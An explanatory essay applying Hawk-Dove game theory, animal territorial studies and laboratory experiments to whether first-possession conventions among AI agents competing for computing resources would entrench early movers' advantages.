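# Whether first-possession conventions among AI agents would lock in early movers' advantages

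## How a convention can settle a dispute without a fight

Suppose two AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, need the same block of time on a cluster of processors, and only one can have it. If both insist, both lose time and work. They can avoid this by following a rule that tells each of them beforehand what to do. The simplest such rule is a first-possession convention, under which the agent that already holds the block keeps it and the other gives way. Biologists have studied the same rule in animals and call it the bourgeois strategy.

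A first-possession rule prevents fights, but it also rewards whoever got there first. Some agents, developers and states will be able to claim computing power, data or network access before others can. If everyone defers to holders to keep the peace, these early movers might keep what they claimed for a very long time. Whether they do depends largely on why latecomers would follow the rule.

Working software already contains rules of this kind. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini described having sixteen copies of the company's Claude model write a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a machine can run. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, git, the software that synchronized their copies of the code, forced it to pick another. Anthropic's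 *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes a similar arrangement in which agents pick up the next free task themselves and a file lock settles simultaneous claims.

These agents share a goal, and software enforces the claim. The case is harder when agents have different owners and no lock stops a challenger from taking what another has claimed. The convention can then survive only if each agent does better by keeping to it.

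### The Hawk-Dove game

The usual model of such a dispute is the Hawk-Dove game. Two agents want the same prize, worth V, and each chooses to fight or to yield. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets V and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets V/2 on average. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each expects (V − C)/2. For the two agents on the cluster, a fight might mean that both jobs run on the same processors until one crashes, and C is the lost work.

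The game is a puzzle only when C is larger than V. When the prize outweighs the risk, as the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, noted, everyone simply fights. With V = 4 and C = 10, an agent's payoffs are these:

| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −3 | 4 |
| **Yield** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that nothing distinguishes the two agents. Agents cannot all keep fighting, because one that switched to yielding would get 0 instead of −3. They cannot all keep yielding either, because one that switched to fighting would get 4 instead of 2. In the remaining mixed equilibrium, each agent fights with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between fighting and yielding. Fighting earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and yielding earns (1 − p)V/2, so the two are equal when p = V/C, which is 0.4 here. The expected payoff is then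 1.2 for either choice, since yielding earns 0.6 × 2 and fighting earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4. Both agents fight in 16 percent of meetings, which lowers each agent's expected payoff to 1.2 from the 2 it would average if they never both fought.

People behave much like this when they have no way to tell one another apart. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had groups of ten or twelve students play a version with a predicted fighting rate of two thirds. Each student played against all the others at once for two minutes and could switch between fighting and yielding at any moment. The average fighting rate reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close.

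### What possession changes

If one agent already holds the block when the other arrives, and both can see this, they can use it as a cue for which part each should play. If every holder is ready to fight and every challenger yields, no fight ever happens. An agent that is the holder in half of its meetings gets 4 in those and 0 in the rest, so it averages 2, compared with 1.2 for agents without a convention.

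That gain doesn't by itself explain why a challenger obeys, since it gets 0 by obeying and would get 4 if the holder yielded. The challenger obeys because the holder will fight back, which makes the expected payoff from fighting (4 − 10)/2 = −3. The holder does best to insist against a challenger who will yield, because insisting earns 4 and yielding earns 2.

An agent could also ignore the cue and do the same thing in every meeting. Among agents who follow possession, one that always yields averages 1 and one that always fights averages 0.5, compared with 2 for one that follows possession. A teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross gives an example with a prize of 50, in which the follower of possession averages 25, the constant fighter 12.5 and the constant yielder 7.5. Following possession does best in both examples, though whether fighting or yielding comes second depends on the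 payoffs.

The convention can be stable without being fair, because the challenger's best choice doesn't depend on how often it gets to be the holder. An agent that is never the holder gets −3 if it fights and 0 if it yields, so it yields at every meeting and the other agent collects 4. After a hundred meetings the totals are 400 and 0, yet neither agent could have done better by changing only its own behavior.

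The permanent latecomer would be better off with no convention, because it would then expect 1.2 per meeting. An agent does better under the possession rule than in the mixed equilibrium only if it is the holder in more than 30 percent of its meetings. But the latecomer cannot end the convention alone. A challenger gains by fighting only if it thinks the chance that the holder will fight is below V/C, here 40 percent, and a holder whose challengers always yield has no reason to fight that rarely.

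Oprea and colleagues tested something close to this lopsided case. For half of each session, they divided the same students into two groups without telling them, and each student played only against members of the other group. In theory, one group should end up always fighting and the other always yielding, for payoffs of 15 and 3. The students moved much of the way toward this outcome, and by the end of a period the share of fighters in the two groups differed by about 60 percentage points. Total earnings rose to 77 percent of the possible maximum, from 55 percent when everyone played everyone, and inequality rose too. One or two members of the yielding group typically kept fighting, so two minutes were not enough for the whole group to yield. Nobody in this experiment held anything first. The division came from who played whom, so the results are evidence about unequal outcomes in general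 more than about possession.

### Signals and populations

Game theorists use the term "correlated equilibrium" for any pattern in which each agent acts on a signal and none can gain by ignoring it while the others follow it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, described it as though chance picked an outcome and then suggested a move to each player.

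One of his examples is the game of chicken, a close relative of Hawk-Dove. If both players yield, each gets 6, and if both fight, each gets 0. If only one fights, the fighter gets 7 and the other gets 2. A random device picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual fighting, with equal probability, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to fight knows the other was told to yield, so they fight and get 7. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to fight or yield, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. Both therefore obey, and they average 5 each. If they had randomized independently, they would have averaged 4⅔.

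Possession is a cruder signal because both sides see all of it. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, count the possession rule in Hawk-Dove as a correlated convention, their term for a rule of this sort that has taken hold in a population. They also recall an example from the philosopher David Lewis, whose hometown telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. By custom, the original caller rang back and the other person waited, but the opposite custom would have worked about as well. In theory, the same is true of a convention in which the holder yields, but in the laboratory experiment in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), possession led people only to the rule that the holder keeps. Aumann's definition does not require fairness, so a signal that picks the same winner every time satisfies it just as a fair coin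 toss does.

Maynard Smith and Parker analyzed populations without assuming that anyone reasons. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better and spread. More exactly, strategy I is stable against strategy J if I earns more than J when the opponent plays I, or if they earn the same in that case and I earns more than J when the opponent plays J. The possession rule meets the first condition because it earns 2 against itself, while the two alternatives earn 0.5 and 1 against it. Oprea and colleagues pointed out that learning and imitation can change a population much as natural selection does. The idea could therefore carry over to software that learns from results.

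Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that individuals swap roles, being the holder in one contest and the challenger in the next. This assumption matters a good deal for early movers. For an agent that is always the challenger, the best-reply argument still works, but it then depends entirely on C being larger than V, and there is reason to doubt that this holds for agents that always lose.

Grafen (1987) gives the reason in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. He treats C, what an animal gives up by losing a fight, as the difference between the future it can expect after losing and the future it could have expected after walking away. Suppose that territories last, that breeding requires one and that vacant ones are rare. An animal that respects ownership then has almost no future to lose, so its C falls towards zero. V also rises, because when the population respects ownership, the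 winner of a territory will probably keep it. Grafen called this the desperado effect. In the running example, a latecomer whose C had dropped from 10 to 3 would expect (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 from fighting and 0 from yielding, so it would fight.

This is a serious qualification, and its reach depends on the stakes. Grafen accepted that ownership could settle disputes over minor or short-lived things, such as the patches of sunlight some butterflies guard. An hour of processor time resembles the patch of sunlight, since another hour will come along, but a standing claim on most of a country's chips does not. AI agents also have no offspring to count, so their developers and the surrounding institutions determine their C: a failed task, wasted computation, or perhaps a ban from the cluster, which is a weak threat to an agent that never gets time there anyway.

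### Arriving first and holding now

The phrase "first possession" covers both who arrived first and who holds the thing now. These are usually the same party. But when a holder leaves for a while and someone else moves in, each side can interpret the convention in its own favor, and the convention may stop preventing fights.

Maynard Smith and Parker recount an experiment on swallowtail butterflies, whose males occupy hilltops and normally retreat at once from a hilltop that another male holds. The experimenter let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest. Similarly, a male hamadryas baboon who had watched another male spend fifteen minutes with a female left the pair alone, and when the experimenter later reversed the roles, the other male deferred.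 But when a male was removed from his troop and returned after other males had taken over his females, only fighting settled who kept them.

Time in possession seems to affect who wins. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds from their territories and released them once replacements had moved in. The resulting contests were longer and more violent than ordinary ones, and the longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. Results conflict for the speckled wood butterfly. According to the University of Maryland's *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, a lecture summary, new owners in England always beat the former owners, while in Sweden the returning owners usually won after long battles, possibly because the territories differed in value or because the males' fighting ability changed during removal.

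Software agents will face the same ambiguity whenever a reservation lapses or a program crashes and restarts. Strictly, the first-possession convention favors whoever currently holds the resource. Arriving first matters because that is usually how an agent becomes the holder.

### Three things that could lock in

"Lock-in" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the convention persists, that the same agents remain the holders, or that the gap between holders and everyone else persists, and these don't have to happen together.

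If the convention locks in, agents keep deferring to holders, perhaps even where another rule would serve them better. Self-interest is one cause, and among people moral force may be another. Sugden (2005) argued in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule tends to acquire moral force when nearly everyone follows it and each follower has an interest in others following it too. In Carlini's project, the rule about claiming tasks was a fixed part of the system, but no agent kept a task permanently because each removed its lock when the work was done.

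Holders are locked in when the same agents keep the same resources. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that this happened by accident at the software company Cursor, where agents held their locks for too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The engineers abandoned the locks, so the holders' persistence helped to end the convention. Holders can also persist without any rule in their favor. Oprea and colleagues reshuffled their students' opening moves before every two-minute period. When the shuffle clearly favored the group that had dominated the previous period, that group dominated again about 90 percent of the time. When it clearly favored the other group, the previous winners still prevailed in roughly half of the cases.

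Lock-in of the gap means that early movers stay ahead of latecomers in what they have, even if they lose the original resource. An agent that used its computing time to build a better model still has the model after it gives up the processors. In the running example, if the two agents dropped the possession rule after a hundred meetings and took turns from then on, the difference of 400 would stop growing but would not shrink.

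## Why possession, and not some other cue, decides who yields

A convention that the holder keeps the resource prevents fights, but so does the opposite convention, in which the holder yields to the challenger. Biologists call this opposite convention paradoxical or anti-bourgeois. In the running example, where the prize is 4 and the damage from a fight is 10, agents that follow it also average 2, and none gains by deviating alone. Arriving first would be worth little under this convention, because the next agent to arrive would get the resource.

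The cue doesn't have to involve possession. Herrmann and Skyrms quote the theorist Ilan Eshel, who pointed out that people could give priority to whoever has the longer thumb and avoid just as many fights. Lewis suggested age or alphabetical order for his telephone callers, and software agents could go by serial number.

Whichever rule a population settles on is hard to dislodge. If one agent follows the reverse convention while the rest respect possession, it gets 2 as a holder, because both sides yield, and expects −3 as a challenger, because both fight. It averages −0.5, while the others average 2. A lone follower of possession does equally badly in a population that follows the reverse convention.

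Yet animals almost always use possession to decide who yields. Kokko and colleagues' survey of 100 papers, cited in *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, found 84 species that follow the first-possession convention and one that follows the reverse. Something in nature must favor possession, and the evidence from animals is a guide to AI agents only if the same thing favors possession among them.

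### Holders with more to gain

Maynard Smith and Parker suggested that winning is often worth slightly more to the holder. An animal that has lived in a territory knows where to find food and shelter. Maynard Smith later added that holding a territory may sometimes help in the fight itself.

If a population has no convention yet, a small difference in what a resource is worth to each agent can decide which convention it adopts. Suppose a block of processor time is worth 5 to the agent whose job is already loaded and 4 to the other agent, and a fight still costs 10. If agents ignore possession, they end up fighting 45 percent of the time, and agents that always fight and agents that always yield both average about 1.24. At that rate, a holder does better by fighting (1.63 against 1.38) and a challenger does better by yielding (1.10 against 0.85). A newcomer that fights as holder and yields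 as challenger therefore averages 1.36 and spreads, while one that does the reverse averages 1.11 and dies out.

The same difference makes a possession convention more likely to arise, but it would not overturn a reverse convention that already existed. A holder that fought back would expect (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, so it would still yield.

Some of the extra value comes from the effort of settling in. A challenger has to settle in wherever it ends up, but a holder has to do so again only if it is displaced. People also seem to value a thing more once they possess it, which economists call the endowment effect. The economist Gintis built a model in which holders fight harder because losing something hurts them more than gaining it would please a challenger. Eswaran and Neary modeled a similar attachment that comes from the work a person has put into a thing.

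### Swapping roles and mistaking them

Under the reverse convention, the holder yields to the challenger, who becomes the new holder and must yield to the next challenger. Two agents that keep meeting could pass the same resource back and forth forever, which biologists call infinite regress, and neither might keep it long enough to use it.

Suppose both agents lose half a unit at each handover, because one job must be saved and another loaded. Agents who respect possession avoid this loss, which the reverse convention imposes at every meeting. The loss alone does not end the reverse convention, because in a single meeting a holder would still rather lose half a unit than enter a fight in which it expects to lose 3. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found that the reverse convention can sometimes survive the losses from swapping, as *Possession is nine tenths of the law* notes.

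Mistakes about who the owner is may also matter. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, modeled a population in which some animals own a site and others search for one. An intruder has a fixed probability of mistaking itself for the owner and behaving as an owner would. An animal scores 1 if it finishes with a site and uninjured, a different fixed amount if it has a site but is injured, and 0 if it has no site.

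In earlier versions of this repeated game, respect for possession could evolve only if owners were more likely to win fights. Mistakes about who was the owner widened the conditions under which the rule could evolve, making it easier for it to do so without that advantage. These mistakes still cause fights, because an intruder that believes it is the owner will attack a real owner who fights back. The three researchers did not think that such mistakes fully explained why the reverse convention is so rare.

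### Which cue comes first

These explanations compare the possession rule with its opposite, but they don't explain why nobody uses thumbs as the cue. One answer is that some cues stand out more than others. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate by picking whatever is most noticeable, and Lewis used this idea to explain how conventions begin. Herrmann and Skyrms model a version of it in which someone has to invent a cue before anyone can use it, so the order of invention can represent how noticeable each cue is.

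Their model is an urn in which each ball is an individual and its color is that individual's strategy. The urn starts with one individual that always fights, one that always yields, and two special balls that bring in new strategies. Each round begins with a random draw.

If the draw produces an ordinary ball, 1 percent of the population, with a minimum of two individuals, meet in random pairs. An individual scores 3 if it fights and the other yields, 1 if it yields and the other fights, 2 if both yield, and 0 if both fight. Each then adds as many copies of itself to the urn as it scored.

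If a special ball is drawn, a newcomer joins with a rule that nobody has used before. The first time one of the special balls is drawn, the rule is "fight if my first trait is larger than yours". The next time, it is the same rule for a second trait, and so on. The other special ball introduces the opposite rules, under which the individual with the smaller trait fights. A trait might be thumb length or feather brightness. Every individual gets random trait values at birth that don't affect its strength, and copies inherit its strategy but not its traits.

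Two followers of the same rule average 2 each, because in every contest one fights and the other yields. If they follow rules about different traits, they average 1.5, which is no better than having no convention. If they follow opposite rules about the same trait, they both fight or both yield every time, and they average 1. Followers of a rule therefore do better as it becomes more common, and the only stable populations are those in which everyone follows the same rule.

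Herrmann and Skyrms ran the model 500 times at each of six lengths and counted a convention as established when more than 75 percent of the population followed a single rule. This happened in 5.6 percent of runs after 100 rounds and in 26.2 percent after 600, the longest they could compute. Conventions became more likely with time, but most populations still had none after 600 rounds.

In a further 300 runs of 400 rounds each, about 59 percent of the rules that took over were the first to appear in their population, and about 21 percent were the third or later. Being the obvious cue is therefore an advantage, but another cue often takes over through early luck. The model may overstate the role of luck because no individual dies and every early success stays in the urn. It also leaves out the advantages of possession, since none of its traits affects what a resource is worth or who would win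 a fight.

### When agents choose whom to meet

Software agents can often choose which server or other agent to deal with, instead of meeting at random as assumed so far, and this can change which convention wins. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated agents that learn both how to behave and whom to visit. In every round, each agent visits one other agent, and the two play a Hawk-Dove game as host and visitor.

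An agent keeps separate numerical weights for fighting as a host, yielding as a host, fighting as a visitor, yielding as a visitor, and visiting each of the other agents. The larger an option's weight, the more likely the agent is to choose it. After each round, the agent shrinks all its weights by a small fraction δ and adds the payoff π to the weight of the option it used, which changes that weight from w to (1 − δ)w + π.

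For example, suppose δ = 0.01 and an agent's weights for fighting and yielding are both 1. If it fights and earns 1, the weights become 1.99 and 0.99, so the probability that it fights next time is about 67 percent. Only visitors update their weights for partners, because hosts can't control who visits them. The agents don't know each other's payoffs and hold no beliefs about what others will do.

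When visitors picked their hosts at random and the payoffs were the same in both roles, the simulations split evenly between the first-possession convention and its reverse. When visitors could learn where to go, the reverse convention became by far the most common outcome. Foley and colleagues saw the same pattern in populations of 20 and 2,000.

The reverse convention, in which agents yield at home and fight away, emerges because hosts who yield attract visitors. Suppose one host happens to yield a few times. Its visitors do well by fighting, so they return and fight again, and the host learns to keep yielding because a fight would gain it nothing. Eventually, a few yielding hosts have crowds of aggressive visitors. Agents occasionally choose at random, so sooner or later one of these hosts visits another and discovers that fighting works there too. It now yields at home and fights away,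 and the rest of the population soon learns to do the same.

Because of this tendency, the reverse convention remained common even when fighting at home was worth somewhat more than fighting away. The first-possession convention regularly won only when the difference was large. In a randomly mixing population, a slight difference can be enough for first possession to win.

People also follow a rule of this kind. In *The Evolution of Conflict Resolution*, from the D'Amore-McKim School of Business, Christoph Riedl, who worked on the simulations, gives the example of two friends sharing appetizers at one friend's home. By custom, the guest gets the last one.

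But a host who gives up an appetizer still has the house, and the simulated hosts likewise lost one payoff by yielding and were hosts again in the next round. Foley and colleagues acknowledged that a severe shortage of territories could produce different results. They concluded that animals defend territories mainly because territories are valuable, and that the convenience of avoiding fights cannot explain why the behavior is so widespread.

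In *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), Smead and Forber argued that when the stakes are low, respect for ownership is a true convention, in the sense that another rule would work as well, but it rarely evolves. When the stakes are high, ownership becomes the predominant outcome but is less of a convention. They also argued that conventional ownership need not begin as a convention. For instance, agents might start by defending things they badly need and later extend the habit to things for which any rule would do.

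The reason possession decides who yields affects how easily a first-possession rule could be replaced. If it is just one of several workable rules, agents could switch to another without giving up much. If holders defend a resource because they depend on it, a new rule would also have to give them a reason to yield. However, high stakes can also drive latecomers to fight if they have nothing to lose.

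### Possession in the laboratory

People don't reliably find every cue that could settle who yields. In *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti had 474 participants, most of them university students, play 30 rounds of a Hawk-Dove game over 50 tokens, worth one euro. Each round paired participants at random within fixed groups of six. If both fought, each lost 25 tokens. If only one fought, the fighter got 50 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each got 15. Without a cue, theory predicts that each would fight 7 times in 12 and earn far less than the average of 25 tokens they would get under either convention.

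The researchers varied the cue that separated the two players before each round:

- In the Gift treatment, a computer gave the tokens to one player at random.
- In the Labor treatment, both players spent a minute moving sliders to set positions on a screen, and the one who placed more of them correctly got the tokens.
- In the Treasure Trove treatment, the tokens went to whoever first found and entered a code hidden behind one of 25 squares.
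- In the Master Red treatment, the winner of the same hunt got only a color label, and nobody held the tokens before the contest.
- In the Lucky Red treatment, the computer assigned the color labels at random, and again nobody held the tokens.

The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession". The researchers published regression estimates and graphs instead of plain percentages, so the rates below are rough figures for a typical participant, implied by those estimates. In Master Red, "holder" means the winner of the hunt. In Lucky Red, it means the color that more often fought while the other yielded in the group's first ten rounds.

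| Treatment | Holder fights | Challenger fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Labor** | 73% | 32% |
| **Treasure Trove** | 67% | 42% |
| **Master Red** | 61% | 31% |
| **Gift** | 57% | 36% |
| **Lucky Red** | 54% | 52% |

Holders fought more often than challengers wherever the cue involved possession, so the participants leaned towards the first-possession convention rather than its reverse. If the two players chose independently, their rates of fighting would mean that only about half of the pairs in the Labor treatment followed possession in a given round, and 37 percent in the Gift treatment.

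Merit seems to have worked mainly by changing how holders behaved. They fought for their tokens more often when they had earned them than when they had received them by luck. Challengers fought at statistically similar rates in all the treatments except Lucky Red, once the researchers controlled for differences such as age and attitude to risk. Merit also worked without possession. A color won in the treasure hunt produced about as much coordination as tokens won the same way.

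In theory, a random color is as good a cue as possession, but only one of the 15 groups in the Lucky Red treatment showed a clear pattern. This is the best evidence that Eshel's thumb rule would not work well among people, at least over 30 rounds. The reason is unclear. The participants had grown up with property law and may have followed its habits in the laboratory. The researchers cited studies of young children as a sign that respect for possession is partly innate, but accepted that their experiment could not separate nature from upbringing.

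Possession also made the results more equal. *Being Bourgeois. The Emergence of Private Property in the Lab* (Fabbri and Rizzolli, 2016), an early report on the project, found similar efficiency with and without possession but much less inequality with it. A 2019 draft of *Possession is nine tenths of the law* described a "bullying" pattern with very unequal outcomes when both possession and merit were absent. This effect depends on the design, though, because the tokens could go to a different person in every round and most participants got a turn as holder.

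The experiment does not test the result of Foley and colleagues, because the participants could not choose whom they met.

### Predictions for software agents

None of these studies involved agents built on language models, so the predictions that follow are inferences. An agent whose data and half-finished job are already on a set of processors usually has more to gain from the next hour on them than a newcomer does. This should favor the first-possession convention for long jobs and make little difference to short tasks that start from nothing. The convention should also be favored when handovers waste time or work. If software can pause and move a job with little waste, the reverse convention, in which the holder yields, could survive.

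Mistakes about ownership should matter less among AI agents than among animals wherever a shared register records who holds what. But good records also make rival cues easier to use. Two programs can compare serial numbers, deadlines or bids as easily as arrival times, whereas two animals would have trouble comparing thumbs. Possession would then get much of its head start from developers, many of whom already use file locks like the ones in Carlini's project. The urn model suggests that the rule that appears first will often, but by no means always, win. Language models may also have picked up human ideas about ownership from their training text.

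The ability to choose partners, however, weakens the first-possession convention. If many servers offer the same service, agents will learn to go where the host yields, and a host that never yields will lose its visitors. Hosts don't face that pressure when a few of them control nearly all of a resource and challengers have nowhere else to go. First possession should therefore be weakest for resources that are plentiful and easy to hand over. It should be strongest where an early claim is worth the most, for resources that are scarce and hard to move, such as large clusters of chips.

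## How an early claim becomes a lasting advantage

Even where everyone respects first possession, arriving early may give an agent very little advantage. If claims expire after an hour, the agent that came second this time may come first next time. A head start becomes a lasting advantage when claims last, when holdings help an agent acquire more, when few new resources appear, and when the same agents always arrive first.

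### A head start of two periods

Suppose there are 100 sites, each able to run one long job, and two agents, A and B, that each want as many as possible. Neither ever gives up a site. A arrives two periods before B, and each claims 10 free sites in every period it is present. A has 20 sites when B arrives. They split the other 80 evenly, so A ends with 60 and B with 40. Each further period of delay would give A five more sites and B five fewer.

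Now suppose that sites help an agent get more sites, perhaps because it can rent them out or use them to improve its software. Each agent starts with one site and doubles its holdings every period. A has four sites when B gets its first, and because both grow at the same rate, A has four times as many from then on. When A has 64 and B has 16, only 20 free sites remain. If they divide these in the same proportion, A ends with 80 and B with 20.

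B was no slower than A once it had started, and its delay was the same two periods as before. Growth also makes longer delays much more harmful. If B started eight periods late, it would still get 10 sites in the steady version, but no sites would be left in the doubling version.

Expiry can undo some of an early mover's advantage. Suppose all the sites are taken, with A holding 80 and B holding 20. Every period, 10 percent of each agent's claims lapse and an even lottery reassigns them. In the first period A loses eight sites, B loses two, and each gets five back, leaving them with 77 and 23. The gap shrinks by a tenth every period, so after seven periods it has fallen from 60 sites to 60 × 0.9⁷, or about 29.

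This depends on the lottery as much as on the expiry. If lapsed sites went to agents in proportion to what they already held, A would get back the eight it had lost and the gap would stay at 60. That could easily happen if the sites went to the fastest claimant or the highest bidder.

If another 100 sites appear and the agents divide them evenly, A's share of the total falls from 80 to 65 percent, but it still has 60 more sites than B. If they divide the new sites in proportion to their holdings, A's lead doubles to 120 sites. B catches up completely only if the agents swap roles, with B arriving two periods early at a second set of 100 sites where holdings from the first set give no advantage.

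| | A's sites | B's sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Each claims 10 sites a period** | 60 | 40 |
| **Holdings double each period** | 80 | 20 |
| **Then 10 percent lapse each period for seven periods, with an even lottery** | 64 | 36 |
| **Or they lapse and return in proportion to holdings** | 80 | 20 |
| **Or 100 new sites appear, divided evenly** | 130 | 70 |
| **Or 100 new sites appear, divided in proportion to holdings** | 160 | 40 |
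| **Or B arrives first at a second set of 100 sites** | 100 | 100 |

### What happens when holders sell

If B could make better use of A's site, B could offer to buy it. Suppose the site earns 1 a period for A and would earn 2 for B. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.95, so they value income one period from now at 95 percent of the same income today. A permanent income of 1 is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. The site is therefore worth 20 to A and 40 to B, and at a price of 30 both gain 10.

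The sale moves the site to an agent that can make better use of it, but A keeps the 30. If B had claimed the site first, it would have had the full 40. A's early arrival has now earned it money instead of a site, and A can spend that money on claiming other things.

Things can also leave their first holder without being sold. *The continuing evolution of ownership* points out that people usually pass resources on. Hunters shared large game with the rest of the group, and in hierarchical societies resources went to people of higher status. In a sale, unlike under these customs, the first claimant gets paid.

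Useful sales can also fail to happen. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) analyzes permanent licenses for resources such as radio spectrum and fisheries. A holder doesn't know how much a buyer would pay, so it asks for more than the license is worth to it. Suppose A has no use for a site, and the next buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The buyer accepts a price of p with probability (20 − p)/20, so A maximizes its expected revenue by asking for 10, and the site stays idle half of the time. Something similar happened when the United States gave out spectrum by lottery. Many winners never meant to use their licenses but held them for years before selling.

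Weyl and Zhang proposed a license that loses a fixed share each period. The holder must either buy that share back at auction or sell the rest. This lowers the price holders ask for, but it also weakens their reason to improve the resource. In the model, a holder that loses 10 percent each period would refuse to spend 95 on an improvement worth 100, because it would keep only 90 of the benefit. The best share is still always above zero, because a very small one barely harms investment and noticeably improves how the resource is allocated.

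### Why permanent claims invite a fight

So far B has accepted whatever A left over. But a challenger yields only while the prize, V, is smaller than the damage from losing a fight, C. V grows with the length of the claim.

Suppose again that a site earns 1 a period, that the discount factor is 0.95, and that C is 10. A permanent claim is worth 20, so a challenger fights because it expects (20 − 10)/2 = 5 from fighting and nothing from yielding. A claim that ends after five periods is worth only about 4.5, so a challenger yields because it expects to lose about 2.7 by fighting. With these numbers, challengers respect claims of up to 13 periods and fight over anything longer.

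A claim with a 10 percent chance of lapsing each period is worth 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.9, so challengers would respect it too. The lottery that narrows the gap between A and B could therefore also help to prevent fights. But this works only if the holder can't count on getting the claim back. Challengers have as much reason to fight for a claim that renews automatically as for a permanent one.

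In the laboratory, people become more willing to fight when winning brings lasting gains. In McBride and Skaperdas (2014), *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, 72 students met in pairs and chose between splitting 100 points and conflict, in which a computer picked one of them as the winner. Whatever they chose, each gave up 30 points in the first round to maintain their position. If both chose to split, they divided the points and gave up the 30 again in any later rounds. If either chose conflict, 30 of the 100 points were destroyed in the first round, but the winner got all 100 in every later round and gave up nothing more, while the loser got nothing.

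The researchers varied the chance that there would be another round:

| Chance of another round | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from conflict | Students choosing conflict | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| **0.5** | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| **0.75** | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Fighting was attractive partly because winning ended the payments. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, conflict would never be worthwhile if maintaining a position were free, because two sides that can divide everything peacefully have no reason to destroy part of it. The students also started as equals, with neither side already holding anything. A latecomer facing a permanent claim has a stronger reason to fight than they did, because it gets nothing by giving way.

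### Latecomers with nothing to lose

The calculation above kept C at 10 no matter how long the claim lasted. But under Grafen's desperado effect, C falls as a latecomer's prospects get worse.

To add this effect to the example, suppose a challenger that fights and loses can never compete again. If it yields, it can wait for the claim to expire, and a lottery then gives it an even chance of getting each new claim. With five-period claims, waiting is worth half the income from the sixth period on, or about 7.7. That is more than the 4.5 it could win by fighting, so it yields. With a permanent claim there is nothing to wait for, so C is zero and it fights. The longest claim that challengers would respect is now 7 periods instead of 13.

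Grafen applied the argument to more than territory. He called a difference between contestants "divisive" if respecting it would make some individuals lose every contest from some point in their lives onward. Adult size is divisive because the smallest adult will always be smaller than its opponent. A rule that older animals win is not divisive, because young animals can win later and so have reason to hold back now. The opposite rule would break down, because old animals would have only defeats ahead and no reason to hold back.

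First possession among AI agents could work like a rule that favors the older party or like one that favors the larger. If agents keep starting new jobs on free machines, sometimes early and sometimes late, each has future claims to protect, just as young people can expect to benefit from the age rule later. If one developer's agents arrive first everywhere because of its general lead, the other agents are like the smallest adult under the size rule, who always has to yield.

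*Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* is much more favorable to the convention. In its model, respect for possession is stable however scarce land is, provided everyone has some chance of owning it. Its conclusion differs from Grafen's because the model keeps the value of winning and the losses from fighting fixed as ownership becomes rarer, an assumption he rejected. His view seems better for claims that last, though his conclusion is weaker if latecomers have other things to lose.

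Some evidence from animals suggests that high stakes remove restraint. Elias, Botero and colleagues (2010), in *High resource valuation fuels "desperado" fighting tactics in female jumping spiders*, found that fights between females were more likely than fights between males to end in injury or death. Females rarely used the ritual displays common among males, and how much each valued the resource predicted the winner better than size or weight did. However, the study compared females with males, not animals facing long claims with animals facing short ones.

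Grafen also warned that latecomers can seem more respectful than they are. An animal looking for a vacant territory or a weak owner will approach many owners and quickly leave. An observer would record a long series of victories for owners and might miss the one serious fight. AI agents that nearly always back off might likewise be looking for a holder they could beat, so logs of their retreats would not prove that they accept the convention.

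### When fights change the number of latecomers

Grafen assumed that vacant territories were rare. But how rare they are depends partly on how animals behave, since fights kill some of the animals waiting for a territory. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, built a model that accounts for this. They also pointed out that desperation alone can't explain why owners fight harder than challengers, because an owner about to lose its territory has just as much at stake.

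In their model, each owner produces one offspring per unit of time. Offspring start life as floaters, which are animals without a territory. When an owner dies, the nearest floater takes its place. Floaters also visit occupied territories at a fixed rate and either challenge the owner or leave. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser dies with probability δ. The number of floaters settles at the level where births balance deaths, so it depends on how often animals fight.

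When owners always defend themselves, a floater must weigh the risk of fighting against the risk of waiting. If the loser of a fight dies with probability δ, and a floater finds vacancies at rate v and dies of causes other than fighting at rate μ, waiting is better when δv is greater than μ. If half of all losers die, for example, waiting is better only if vacancies appear at more than twice the rate at which floaters die of other causes.

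Vacancies turn up often only if owners die often. Kokko and colleagues showed that for floaters never to challenge owners, the owners' death rate from causes other than fights must be above 1/(1 + δ). Since δ can't be greater than 1, complete respect for owners requires them to die at more than half the rate at which they produce offspring, so they can't last very long.

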